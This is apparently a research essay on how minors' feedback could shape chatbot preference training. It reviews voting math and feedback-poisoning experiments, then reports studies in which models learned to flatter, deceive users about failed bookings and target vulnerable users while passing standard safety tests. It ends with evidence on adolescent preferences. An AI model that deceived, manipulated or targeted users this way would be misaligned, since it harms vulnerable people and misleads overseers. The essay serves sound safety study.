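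A reward model can learn both results because it scores each answer together with its prompt, so an answer like A can score differently on different prompts. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 66% preference for A means A scores 0.66 higher than B, and a 46.75% preference means it scores 0.13 lower. With enough examples, the reward model can favour answers like A when the prompt mentions a classmate and answers like B otherwise.

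Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest majority into a nearly uniform result. With enough training, the chatbot may give answer A to almost everyone who asks about school friendships, rather than to 66% of them. That includes parents and teachers, although 55% of adults in the example preferred B.

Young users' ratings may or may not change the answers adults get on other subjects. The reward model doesn't divide conversations into fixed subjects, so what it learns from quarrels between classmates might also affect how it scores answers about quarrels between colleagues, especially if it was trained on few ratings of those. It might instead tie the preference to words such as "homework" or "my form tutor". In that case most adults would be unaffected, and young people would get the kind of answer their peers had approved.

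Minors probably dominate only narrow subjects. Even on schoolwork, university students and other adult learners may well outnumber schoolchildren. Although 54% of American teenagers have used chatbots for schoolwork, tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of ChatGPT messages in the study that left out declared minors. Minors are more likely to be the majority on questions that hardly anyone asks after leaving school, such as how to handle a classmate's rumour.

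Leaving minors out doesn't make the result neutral on such questions. In the example, B would win on school friendships with 55% of adult ratings, and a small number of adults would decide how the chatbot talks to young people about their friends. That is better only if B is the better advice, which we can't determine by counting votes.

### What pooling hides

Age is an example of hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as information that affects people's judgments but that the reward model doesn't receive. In the paper's main example, a company builds a chatbot to help high-school students apply to college and asks them which answers they find helpful. Most of the students come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on the students'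 feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most students benefit slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

A choice between two answers shows which one a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose that 80% of students find the information a small nuisance, worth -1 to each, and 20% find it very valuable, worth +20 to each. Including it is worth an average of +3.2 per student, but students would vote against it by 80% to 20%.

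Preference training could serve minors poorly when adults give most of the ratings. A suggestion to talk to a parent or school counsellor might mildly annoy many adults, but it could be the most useful part of the conversation for some 13-year-olds. Including minors' ratings in proportion to their numbers would not fix this, because adults' ratings would still outnumber theirs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference training combines groups' preferences according to a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to each of the alternatives. With two answers, this is an ordinary majority vote, but with three or more, an answer can win even though a majority prefers one of the others.

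In this invented example, a model could give three replies to the 15-year-old whose friend has stopped answering. The candid reply asks whether she might have said something hurtful, the soothing one assures her that the friend is to blame, and the drastic one tells her to block the friend. Adults give 60% of the ratings and rank the replies, from best to worst, as candid, soothing, drastic. Minors give the other 40% and rank them soothing, drastic, candid.

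| Reply | Preferred to candid | Preferred to soothing | Preferred to drastic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Soothing | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Drastic | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The candid reply beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, but the soothing reply gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to the drastic one. If the developer had not shown raters the drastic reply, the candid reply would have scored highest. Adding or removing a poor answer from the comparison data can therefore change the result even if nobody's opinion changes.

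The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair of answers equally often, and real ratings are much patchier. Collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the answer with the highest average value from comparisons alone if the hidden context is unknown.

Disagreement between groups is harmless if individual differences act like random noise that affects every answer in the same way, because pooled scores then still rank the answers by their average value. Pooled scores can misrank answers when a group consistently values a certain kind of answer more or less than others do. One advantage of pooling is that it limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous.

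Researchers tested how reward models are affected by hidden context, meaning information that shapes annotators' choices but is missing from the training data. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful answer for one part and the less harmful answer for another. They trained reward models on each part separately and on both together, then had them score pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness choices scored the harmful reply higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness choices and 25.1% for the combined model. The combined model had no record of which instruction the annotators had followed, so it traded helpfulness off against harmlessness even where safety should have come first.

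A developer can detect some of this disagreement without knowing anyone's age. When the team trained reward models to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, the text of the conversation explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A similar drop in a company's user ratings would suggest that groups of users want different things, though it would not show that age was the reason.

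### How few votes can change a model

Another weakness of the Borda count is that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example with three replies, the adults could make the candid reply win by pretending to prefer the drastic reply to the soothing one. The soothing reply's average would fall from 70% to 40%, below the candid reply's 60%. Ordinary users are unlikely to do this, but someone who wants to change a model might.

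Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLM Hypnosis* whether a single user's votes could teach a model false claims. They simulated a user who got a model to produce false statements and then approved them, mixed those votes with ordinary feedback, and trained models with 7 billion parameters on the result. In one test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the simulated user and promoted false claims about an invented animal. The share of multiple-choice questions on which the model picked the false claim rose from 5% to as much as 65%. Its score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer that checked only overall quality could have missed the problem.

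Diluting the planted votes with ordinary feedback didn't reduce their effect much. In a test with false financial news, 100 planted votes among 10,000 ordinary examples still led the model to choose the false story 73% of the time, compared with 34% without them. The effect depended mainly on the number of planted votes rather than their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because planted votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and doesn't cancel them out.

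The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Planted votes for false facts then had little effect at the usual volumes, and even 5,000 planted votes out of 10,000 led the model to make the false claim in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 planted votes. The experiments used small, openly available models, and companies may filter out suspicious feedback before training.

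If Hillel and colleagues are right about the cause, honest ratings from a few hundred adolescents who like the same kind of reply to the same kind of problem could similarly push the model in one direction. Adults' ratings of recipes and spreadsheets would do little to offset this. The effect would probably be weaker than that of one simulated user repeating the same vote, because real adolescents would disagree with each other.

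Votes can also matter when a company compares finished models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public votes. Removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, and such upsets shift scores most. The two versions must have been almost tied, so a company choosing between them would have lost little by picking either. But a few enthusiastic raters of any age could decide a launch test that close.

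Excluding minors would not protect a model from deliberate manipulation, since a manipulator can be an adult or claim to be one. Limiting how many ratings each person can contribute would reduce the influence of manipulators and heavy users of any age. It would have less effect on the influence of a large group of young people who each give one honest rating and mostly agree.

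## An experiment in which 2% of users were easily swayed

A model can learn to answer the same question differently for different people, so a small group of raters might change how a chatbot treats people like themselves without changing anyone else's answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In one version, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and kept giving everyone else sensible advice.

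### Training on simulated ratings

The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model that already had safety training. Another model wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In each round, Llama responded to a new batch of situations, and a model playing the user rated each response from 1 to 10. The team treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then updated Llama with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from individual ratings. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

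The team began with four settings in which every user was "gameable", its word for someone whose approval a model can win by harmful means. The average ratings below come from the conference version of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025).

In therapy-talk, users described a problem such as drinking, gambling or anger and wanted permission to give in to it. The model learned to give permission. It told a chef in recovery that a small hit of heroin before a food critic's visit was a great idea. The average rating rose from 4.3 to 8.6.

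In the booking-assistance task, users asked for a ticket, a room or a table, but the booking system returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give the model lower ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Ratings rose from 2.9 to 8.3.

In the action-advice scenario, users were unsure whether to do something risky. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. It assured a transplant patient that skipping one dose of anti-rejection medicine wouldn't make much difference. Ratings were already high and rose from 8.4 to 9.5.

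In political-questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever politics it could infer from the question, including support for political violence. Ratings rose from 6.8 to 9.6.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The team also trained Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and concluded that various safety-trained models can learn to exploit users in this way.

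### When 98% of users rated sensibly

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every user would reward harmful encouragement, especially in therapy-talk, so they divided the users in that setting into two groups. "Gameable" users had profiles that described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved of replies that endorsed what they wanted to do. The other users had profiles that described them as independent, and they preferred replies that were kind but set limits. The model could read the profile, which stood in for a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

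| Average rating, 1 to 10 | From gameable users | From other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| After training with only gameable users | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| After training with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

When all the users in training were gameable, the model became terrible for everyone else. When only 2% were gameable, it improved its ratings from both groups by treating them differently. To illustrate this, the team wrote two profiles of Mateo, a 35-year-old restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. The profiles differed only in his character traits. When Mateo was open to feedback, the model praised him for recognising the harm and asked about its causes. When he believed that the chatbot was infallible, it blamed his "weak and incompetent" staff and family and told him to yell more often.

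In a blog post about the experiment, *targeted manipulation and deception emerge when optimizing*, the team reports that gameable users received almost as much harmful advice when they were 2% of users as when they were a larger share. But the ratings they gave rose only about half as much, so the replies may have been less extreme. The team suspects that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share, as Hillel and colleagues found with planted votes.

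A company watching only its average rating would have missed the harm. The average, weighted by the size of the two groups, rose from about 6.7 to 7.1, which would look like a modest improvement in an A/B test. Users noticed the GPT-4o update's flattery within days because it affected so many people, but harm to 2% of users could last much longer.

### How the model recognised its targets

The word "gullible" in a profile is an obvious hint, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues in tests where half of the users were gameable. In one test, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red even faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible.

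In other tests there was no profile. The model quickly learned to recognise gameable users when their first messages differed clearly from other people's. When the differences were subtle, it did poorly after one message but better after two. When the first messages were identical, it could use only what users wrote next, and it made more mistakes. In that test, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users. A model that targets people on weak evidence will therefore harm some people who never rewarded the behaviour.

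The ratings in the table give a rough estimate of how high the chance that a user is gameable must be before harmful encouragement raises the model's expected rating. Such encouragement raised the rating by about 4.3 points with a gameable user and lowered it by about 5.4 points with anyone else, so the chance must be above 5.4/(4.3 + 5.4), or a little over 55%. If 2% of users are gameable, a cue must be about 60 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance that high. Favourite colour easily exceeded this ratio because the researchers had made it a perfect cue.

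### Two remedies that mostly failed

The team first mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of annotators' choices and a similar dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Even when this data made up to 75% of the training examples, it reduced harm only slightly in some settings and did not solve the problem in therapy-talk.

Next, they had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. For this check, they tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, and a harm score from 1 to 5 with a cut-off at 2. They also tried keeping the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the improvement in booking assistance was small.

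Filtering failed partly because the judge missed subtle manipulation in the booking-assistance and action-advice tasks. The team had told the judge that users couldn't see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive. The model stopped lying about bookings but began to talk people out of making them. For example, it warned someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles could be tiring. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, co-author Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because the incentive to manipulate remains after each fix.

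In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained. Suppose replies with a harm score of 1 get an average rating of 5, replies with a score of 2 get a 7, and the filter removes everything above 2. The model can still learn that more harmful replies get higher ratings, and then produce replies more harmful than any in its training data. A developer that used minors' ratings but removed the obviously harmful conversations would face the same problem if, among the remaining conversations, more harmful replies got higher ratings.

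### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on the trained models, and on each a higher score is worse. The first measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of the model's quiz answers. The second measures how much the model's feedback on a piece of writing or maths depends on whether the user likes it or wrote it. The third measures how often at least one of 25 continuations of a sentence is toxic.

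| Model | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original on all three tests. The tests don't include the profiles that triggered its harmful behaviour, so it behaved normally. The model trained with extra safety data scored better than the original on all three, although it still gave harmful advice in therapy-talk. A developer relying on these scores would have concluded that the extra safety data worked.

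In a reply to a comment on the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that adding the gameable users' traits to the test questions would expose much more of the problem and require few resources. A developer could do the same for young users by running each safety test with the language, topics and account details of a 15-year-old, then comparing the results with an adult's. This would be worthwhile even if the developer never trained on minors' ratings.

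Reading the model's reasoning is less reliable. When the team had the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning occasionally described exploiting a vulnerable user, but more often it justified the harmful advice as good for the person.

### Later studies

These results are from 2024, and the models were small by today's standards. In the closest follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users, then compared this gap with the model's size.

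In therapy-talk, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of -0.84 between size and the gap. In action-advice and political-questions, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features such as whether the chatbot played a therapist and whether it had to infer the user's type from their writing. In action-advice, the cue was how strongly a message seemed to seek approval. A chatbot might notice a teenager from a cue more like that than like the word "gullible" in a profile, so the larger models' worse results there are worrying. But all 11 models were older open ones, and the trend may not continue in much larger models with better safety training.

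The training method gave each model some protection. Each model learned from several of its own replies to the same message, and training can't reward a harmful reply that the model never writes. Training on replies from other sources bypassed this protection. Using stored ratings of an older chatbot's answers would also mean training on replies from another source.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites other proposed remedies, which add a reward aimed specifically at deception or use signals from a model's monitoring of itself. The failure of ordinary safety data and filtering in 2024 therefore doesn't mean that no remedy can work.

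### Would a model treat minors this way?

Age would be an easy cue to learn. Teenagers mention homework, teachers and parents, and a chatbot with memory may have stored a user's age or school year. The favourite-colour test shows that the cue needn't have a logical connection to the behaviour, as long as it predicts what users will reward. Reward models trained on real ratings also pick up on context. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varied so much between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could predict ratings by recognising the type instead of judging the answer.

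However, the experiment had no real users, and the researchers decided in advance who would reward harm. The therapy-talk profiles listed an age, but the published examples are all adults, and the researchers never tested age as the cue. In action-advice, they also made harmful choices consistently lead to good experiences. They aimed to show that targeting can happen, not to estimate how often it does.

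Two examples, neither about minors, suggest that real people give feedback of this kind. Liu and colleagues found a user in real chat logs who praised a chatbot for answers it gave after a jailbreak. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback taught models to mislead real annotators about whether answers were correct.

It is harder for a model to tell that a young user is gameable than to tell that a user is young. The gameable users in the experiment consistently rewarded encouragement to do harmful things, whereas 15-year-olds differ from one another. If, hypothetically, 20% of 15-year-olds rewarded such encouragement, signs of youth alone would leave the model far below the 55% confidence it needed in therapy-talk. It would need another cue, such as a message that asks for permission, and that cue would probably identify gameable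 adults too. Mild flattery is a more realistic risk because other users would mark it down less than encouragement to take drugs, so the model could gain reward from it with much less confidence that a user was gameable.

The experiment also gives a reason to include young people's ratings. Independent users received good advice in the 2% version because people like them had rewarded it in training. When the team trained only on gameable users, the independent users' average rating fell to 1.4. Likewise, if a developer excluded all minors, it would lose the ratings of adolescents who dislike being flattered or encouraged to take risks. The model's treatment of young people would then depend on what it learned from the adults who write most like them, some of whom may be gameable.

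Developers could instead ask adolescents to judge conversations they weren't part of. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't target that person's weaknesses. It could still learn to exploit a weakness that most of the annotators share. After Carroll's talk, someone asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that developers could exclude their ratings. Carroll thought it might be possible, since the trained model could sometimes explain which traits made a user vulnerable. Such a filter would select people by how they rate, so it would remove some adults and keep many 15-year-olds.

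## What adolescents prefer, and whether they would reward risk

In the closest published test of young people's preferences, American adolescents read two conversations with a chatbot and mostly preferred the warmer one. Both chatbots gave sound advice, so the result doesn't show whether adolescents would approve of flattery or dangerous advice. The evidence on dangerous advice is less direct and comes from research on how adolescents take risks and respond to approval, and on how young adults judge unsafe answers.

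### A warm chatbot and a plainer one

For *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Each parent and adolescent read two short conversations in random order. In both, a student complains that classmates ignored the student's ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages the student to tell the group how that felt. The researchers generated the conversations with GPT-4.5 and kept them almost the same length (175 and 179 words).

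One chatbot, which Kim and colleagues call relational, talks like a close friend. It tells the student that it cares and is proud, and adds, "I've got your back no matter what happens." The other, which they call transparent, is kind but more distant. It mentions that AI doesn't experience feelings, and talks about what research shows and what many students feel.

| Adolescents' average score, 1 to 5 | Relational | Transparent |
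|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study trusted the warm chatbot more, and they may well have found it more helpful too. They rated it 0.41 points higher for helpfulness, a larger difference than the one in trust. Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant in their model (p = 0.08), while the difference in trust was. A difference in helpfulness would matter to developers, since helpfulness is what they most often ask annotators to judge.

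Participants then chose the chatbot they would rather have.

| Choice | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out 31 adolescents and 19 parents who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. Of all the adolescents, about 60% chose the relational chatbot, and almost 10% didn't want to talk to either.

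### Who preferred the warm chatbot

Adolescents who chose the relational chatbot reported more anxiety than those who chose the transparent one, by 6.4 points on a scale with a population average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. They also reported more stress, by 4.2 points. Their parents rated the adolescents' family relationships 5.3 points worse. Parents' reports of depression didn't differ significantly between the groups.

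Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that warm chatbots appeal especially to vulnerable adolescents, who may come to rely on them too much. The difference in anxiety could also arise because the 35 or so adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot, which kept its distance, were unusually calm. They averaged 44.9 for anxiety, while those who chose the relational chatbot averaged 51.3, which is close to normal. The family relationship scores fit the researchers' view better, because the relational group's average of 46.6 was somewhat below normal.

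The study took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether anxiety leads adolescents to prefer warm chatbots or whether using such chatbots makes them more anxious. It also didn't measure reliance on AI.

Age made little difference within the group. Younger adolescents trusted the relational chatbot slightly more than older ones did, but they also liked the transparent chatbot slightly more and found it more helpful. Boys rated the relational chatbot a little higher than girls did on all five measures. All of these correlations were weak, between 0.12 and 0.16.

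### What the choice does not measure

The student in the conversations had done nothing wrong, so neither chatbot had anything to correct. The relational one assured the student that "Your ideas matter so much" without hearing them. But sycophancy is harmful when it endorses a false belief or a bad plan, and the relational chatbot endorsed neither. An adolescent could reasonably prefer it, as more than half of the parents did.

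The advice also differed slightly. The transparent chatbot suggested that groups sometimes overlook good ideas by accident, while the relational one did not explain the classmates' behaviour. Some participants may have been responding to this difference rather than to the tone.

Participants read conversations rather than chatting themselves, so the adolescents were more like annotators than like users rating advice about their own problems. The warm chatbot might appeal more to a student whose own classmates had just ignored her, or its appeal might fade after a week of praise for her bravery.

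The parents' figures are harder to interpret. According to the paper's description of its procedure, parents chose a chatbot for their own lives, but according to its introduction and questionnaire, they chose one for their child. The questionnaire is probably the better guide. It also labelled the parents' options as the friendly "best-friend" chatbot and the honest "helper" chatbot, while the adolescents' options had no such labels. The word "honest" may have led some parents to choose the transparent chatbot.

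The 13-point difference between adolescents and parents therefore mixes the effect of age with the effects of the labels and of the person the choice was for. Adults choosing for themselves might like warmth as much as adolescents do. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), for example, 54.6% of 500 participants who tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best.

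### What these choices would do to a reward model

Despite these problems, the figures give a rough idea of how adolescents' preferences could change a reward model. Leaving out the people who liked both chatbots equally, the relational chatbot won 82.9% of adolescents' choices and 65.0% of parents'. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of one side's share divided by the other's:

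- adolescents: ln(66.8/13.8) = 1.58
- parents: ln(53.4/28.8) = 0.62

Pooling the two groups' choices, weighted by their share of the ratings, gives the following gaps.

| Adolescents' share of ratings | Relational chatbot's win rate | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.0% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 66.8% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 70.3% | 0.86 |
| 60% | 75.7% | 1.14 |
| 100% | 82.9% | 1.58 |

Parents already prefer a chatbot that talks like a close friend, and adding adolescents' ratings strengthens that preference, whatever share of the total they make up. If adolescents supplied 10% of the ratings, a developer that excluded those ratings would lower the gap from 0.70 to 0.62 and still end up with a chatbot that talks this way. Someone who thinks this style is bad for young people would have to object to the adults' ratings as well.

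The size of the gap still matters because a larger gap pushes the chatbot further towards warmth during reinforcement learning. If adolescents supply most of the ratings on a narrow subject such as school friendships, the gap on that subject could be nearly twice as large as it would be with ratings from parents alone.

These numbers depend on how ties are counted. If each "both" answer counts as half a vote for each chatbot, the gaps fall to 1.18 for adolescents and 0.50 for parents, but the order stays the same.

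### Do adolescents take more risks?

A developer might worry more about a 15-year-old giving a thumbs-up to advice on how to climb onto the school roof than about warmth. *Heightened adolescent risk taking*, a research review, reports that surveys agree that adolescents engage in many risky behaviours in everyday life more than children or adults do.

Results from laboratory experiments are less consistent. The same review builds on the first meta-analysis of these experiments, in which Defoe and colleagues found that adolescents took more risks than adults but no more than children. Adolescents took fewer risks than children when the task let participants decline the gamble. Chatbot users can always decline in this sense, by ignoring the advice.

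The details of the task seem to matter a good deal. Scientific American's *Teenagers are no more risk taking than children* reports that adolescents in the meta-analysis were especially willing to take risks when they could see the outcome immediately, whether it was good or bad. In *Do adolescents always take more risks than adults?*, Rosenbaum, Venkatraman and colleagues (2021) suspected that age differences also depend on how people learn about a risk. They had adolescents and adults make the same 24 choices twice, once from a description of the options and once after sampling them repeatedly.

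People who rate a chatbot's advice have usually only read a description of an action. Any outcome comes later, and giving a thumbs-up carries no risk. The immediate excitement that seems to tempt adolescents in experiments is therefore mostly missing when they rate an answer.

Adolescents who take risks also don't necessarily approve of advice to take them. A 16-year-old who drinks at parties may still give a thumbs-up to an honest answer about how much alcohol is dangerous, and a thumbs-down to a lecture. Her ratings would favour useful safety information. A developer that excluded adolescents' ratings as reckless would lose this feedback, although it would also avoid ratings from another 16-year-old who wanted tips on drinking faster.

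### Friends, observers and advice

The best-known finding about adolescent risk-taking is that friends increase it. In the Stoplight task, participants drive through a series of intersections as fast as they can and decide whether to risk running the lights. Adolescents took more risks when peers watched than when they were alone, but two groups of adults did not. *The Influence of Different Kinds of Incentives on Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* reviews this and similar experiments. The peer effect disappeared when the group included a slightly older adult, or when the participant's mother or an adult stranger was present.

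Peers don't always make adolescents take more risks. In *Explore with Me*, adolescents pumped up a virtual balloon that could burst at any time, and they were less inclined to take risks when peers watched them.

People usually rate chatbot answers alone, when age differences in risk-taking may be smallest. In *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts*, about 60 adolescents and adults chose between safe and risky gambles under four conditions. For the high-risk gambles, the two age groups didn't differ significantly when they chose in private. When someone observed them, adolescents took clearly more risks than adults.

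In the other two conditions, participants received advice. Adolescents still took more risks than adults when advised to play safe, but took fewer when advised to take the risk. Both kinds of advice seem to have influenced the adults more. If people respond to chatbots in the same way, a chatbot's risky advice could change an adult's behaviour at least as much as an adolescent's. The experiment didn't measure whether participants liked the advice, though.

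Adolescents are more easily influenced than adults in other settings. In *Neural correlates of social influence on risk perception during development*, Knoll, Gaule and colleagues (2020) asked girls aged 12 to 14 and women aged 23 to 29 to rate how risky everyday situations were. The researchers then showed them ratings that supposedly came from a group of teenagers or adults, and asked again. The girls moved their ratings towards the group's more than the women did, and both age groups followed adults' ratings more than teenagers'.

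The two findings are compatible, because one concerns what people choose to do and the other what they report thinking. Ratings are more like reports than choices. Adolescents who saw how others had rated an answer might copy them, and the developer would then learn less about what each young person thought. Ordinary thumbs-up buttons in chatbots don't have this problem, since users don't see one another's ratings.

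### Do likes matter more to adolescents?

A warm chatbot offers approval, so adolescents might reward it more than adults do if approval matters more to them. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of whether approval does matter more to adolescents, analysed 1.7 million Instagram posts. It compared 7,718 users estimated to be 13 to 19 years old with 8,895 estimated to be 30 to 39.

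In their model, people post again sooner after receiving more likes than they expected, and later after receiving fewer. The learning rate, which measures how strongly each surprise changes a person's posting pace, was 44% higher among adolescents, but individuals varied so much that the standardised difference between the groups was only 0.08. If the learning rates followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher learning rate than a randomly chosen adult only about 52% of the time.

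In an experiment, the same researchers had 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 people aged 30 to 40 post memes on an imitation social network. Each post got about 30 likes at first and 6 to 18 later. The drop worsened the younger group's mood by 5.96 points on average and the older group's by 2.71. The effect was again small, and the drop didn't change how quickly either group posted.

Both studies measured how people react to receiving likes, whereas someone who rates a chatbot is giving approval. The research therefore supports only an indirect argument, that adolescents enjoy a chatbot's praise more than adults do and so rate responses that praise them more highly. The small effects suggest that any difference between the age groups would be modest.

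Sherman and colleagues did study giving likes, in a smaller experiment. They showed 34 adolescents aged 13 to 18 photos in an imitation of Instagram while scanning their brains. According to *The Developing Brain in the Digital Era*, 42 of the 148 photos showed risky or deviant behaviour, such as smoking or drinking, 66 were neutral, and the rest came from the participant's own account. The researchers made up the number of likes on other people's photos but told participants that the likes came from earlier participants.

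The adolescents were more likely to like a photo that already had many likes, according to a summary in *Infant Safe Sleep Practices as Portrayed on Instagram*. *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies Investigating Social Networking* reports that areas of the brain involved in self-control were less active when teenagers looked at risky photos. However, brain activity doesn't reveal what someone would approve of, and a photo of someone smoking is not advice to smoke. The finding about popular photos is more relevant. Like the girls' changing risk ratings, it indicates that adolescents' approval depends partly on what they think others approve of.

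### How younger adults judge unsafe answers

Research on safety ratings comes closer to what developers do, although it covers adults. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. In one part, a diverse group of Americans judged the chatbot's last answer in each of 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a "yes" to any of them counted as rating the conversation unsafe.

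The youngest group in the dataset is "Gen Z", with no separate category for minors. The raters were paid contractors, so those in the Gen Z group were probably all young adults.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed this part of the dataset together with a larger part that included raters from India. Across all 252 raters, age was a strong predictor of judgments, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. According to one sentence in the results, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but in the statistical table, a graph and the discussion, younger raters called more conversations unsafe. The table is the best guide, and it suggests that younger adults were more cautious.

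This doesn't hold for every conversation. In one, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Fewer Gen Z raters (55%) than raters in Generation X or older (67%) called it unsafe. The overall age difference was also smaller among Black and East Asian raters than among several other groups.

*GRASP* (2023) reanalyzed the 350 American conversations to test whether raters in the same age group agreed with one another more than with everyone else. Gen Z raters did not, and race or ethnicity was the only trait that mattered on its own. This is compatible with younger raters being more cautious on average, because they can call more answers unsafe without agreeing on which ones.

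Age did matter in a second dataset the same researchers examined, in which about 4,300 people from 21 countries judged whether social media posts were offensive. People aged 18 to 30 agreed with one another slightly more than with other age groups. Whether a developer would notice an age difference may therefore depend on the task and the countries it recruits raters from.

If younger adults are more cautious, their ratings might bring a crowd's judgment closer to experts'. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority verdict with a safety expert's on 350 conversations. In 30% of them, the expert found a problem and the crowd didn't, while the reverse happened in 4%. But more caution helps only if raters apply it to the right conversations, and none of the three papers tests whether younger raters agreed with the experts more often.

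We also can't safely assume that 14-year-olds are even more cautious. The raters judged other people's conversations using a detailed list of questions. A teenager who wants to know how to get into a nightclub may see the same answer very differently when it is addressed to her. The results are evidence against the assumption that younger people always tolerate more risk, but they don't establish what minors would do.

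### Joke answers

Some adolescents give false answers in surveys because they find it funny. *Family Characteristics, Transgender Identity and Emotional Symptoms in Adolescence* describes how some exaggerate their symptoms and bad behaviour, or claim to belong to a minority. Researchers try to identify these respondents by looking for combinations of answers that are very unlikely to be true.

One way to detect unreliable answers is to ask about something that doesn't exist. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* describes a 1970s survey in which about 4% of respondents reported using an invented drug. In a Norwegian school study with nearly 12,000 participants, those who reported using the fictitious "Zetacyclin" also reported unusually heavy use of heroin and LSD. Because real use of those drugs was rare, removing these respondents substantially changed the national estimates.

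Such answers may be uncommon in well-run surveys. *Adolescents with same-sex interest* excluded anyone who complained about at least six of eight physical conditions at school, such as noise and poor chairs, and also reported brushing their teeth less than once a week. This removed 1.6% of boys and 0.4% of girls in comprehensive school, and smaller shares of older students. The filter catches only people who exaggerate in this way, so the true number of jokers was probably higher.

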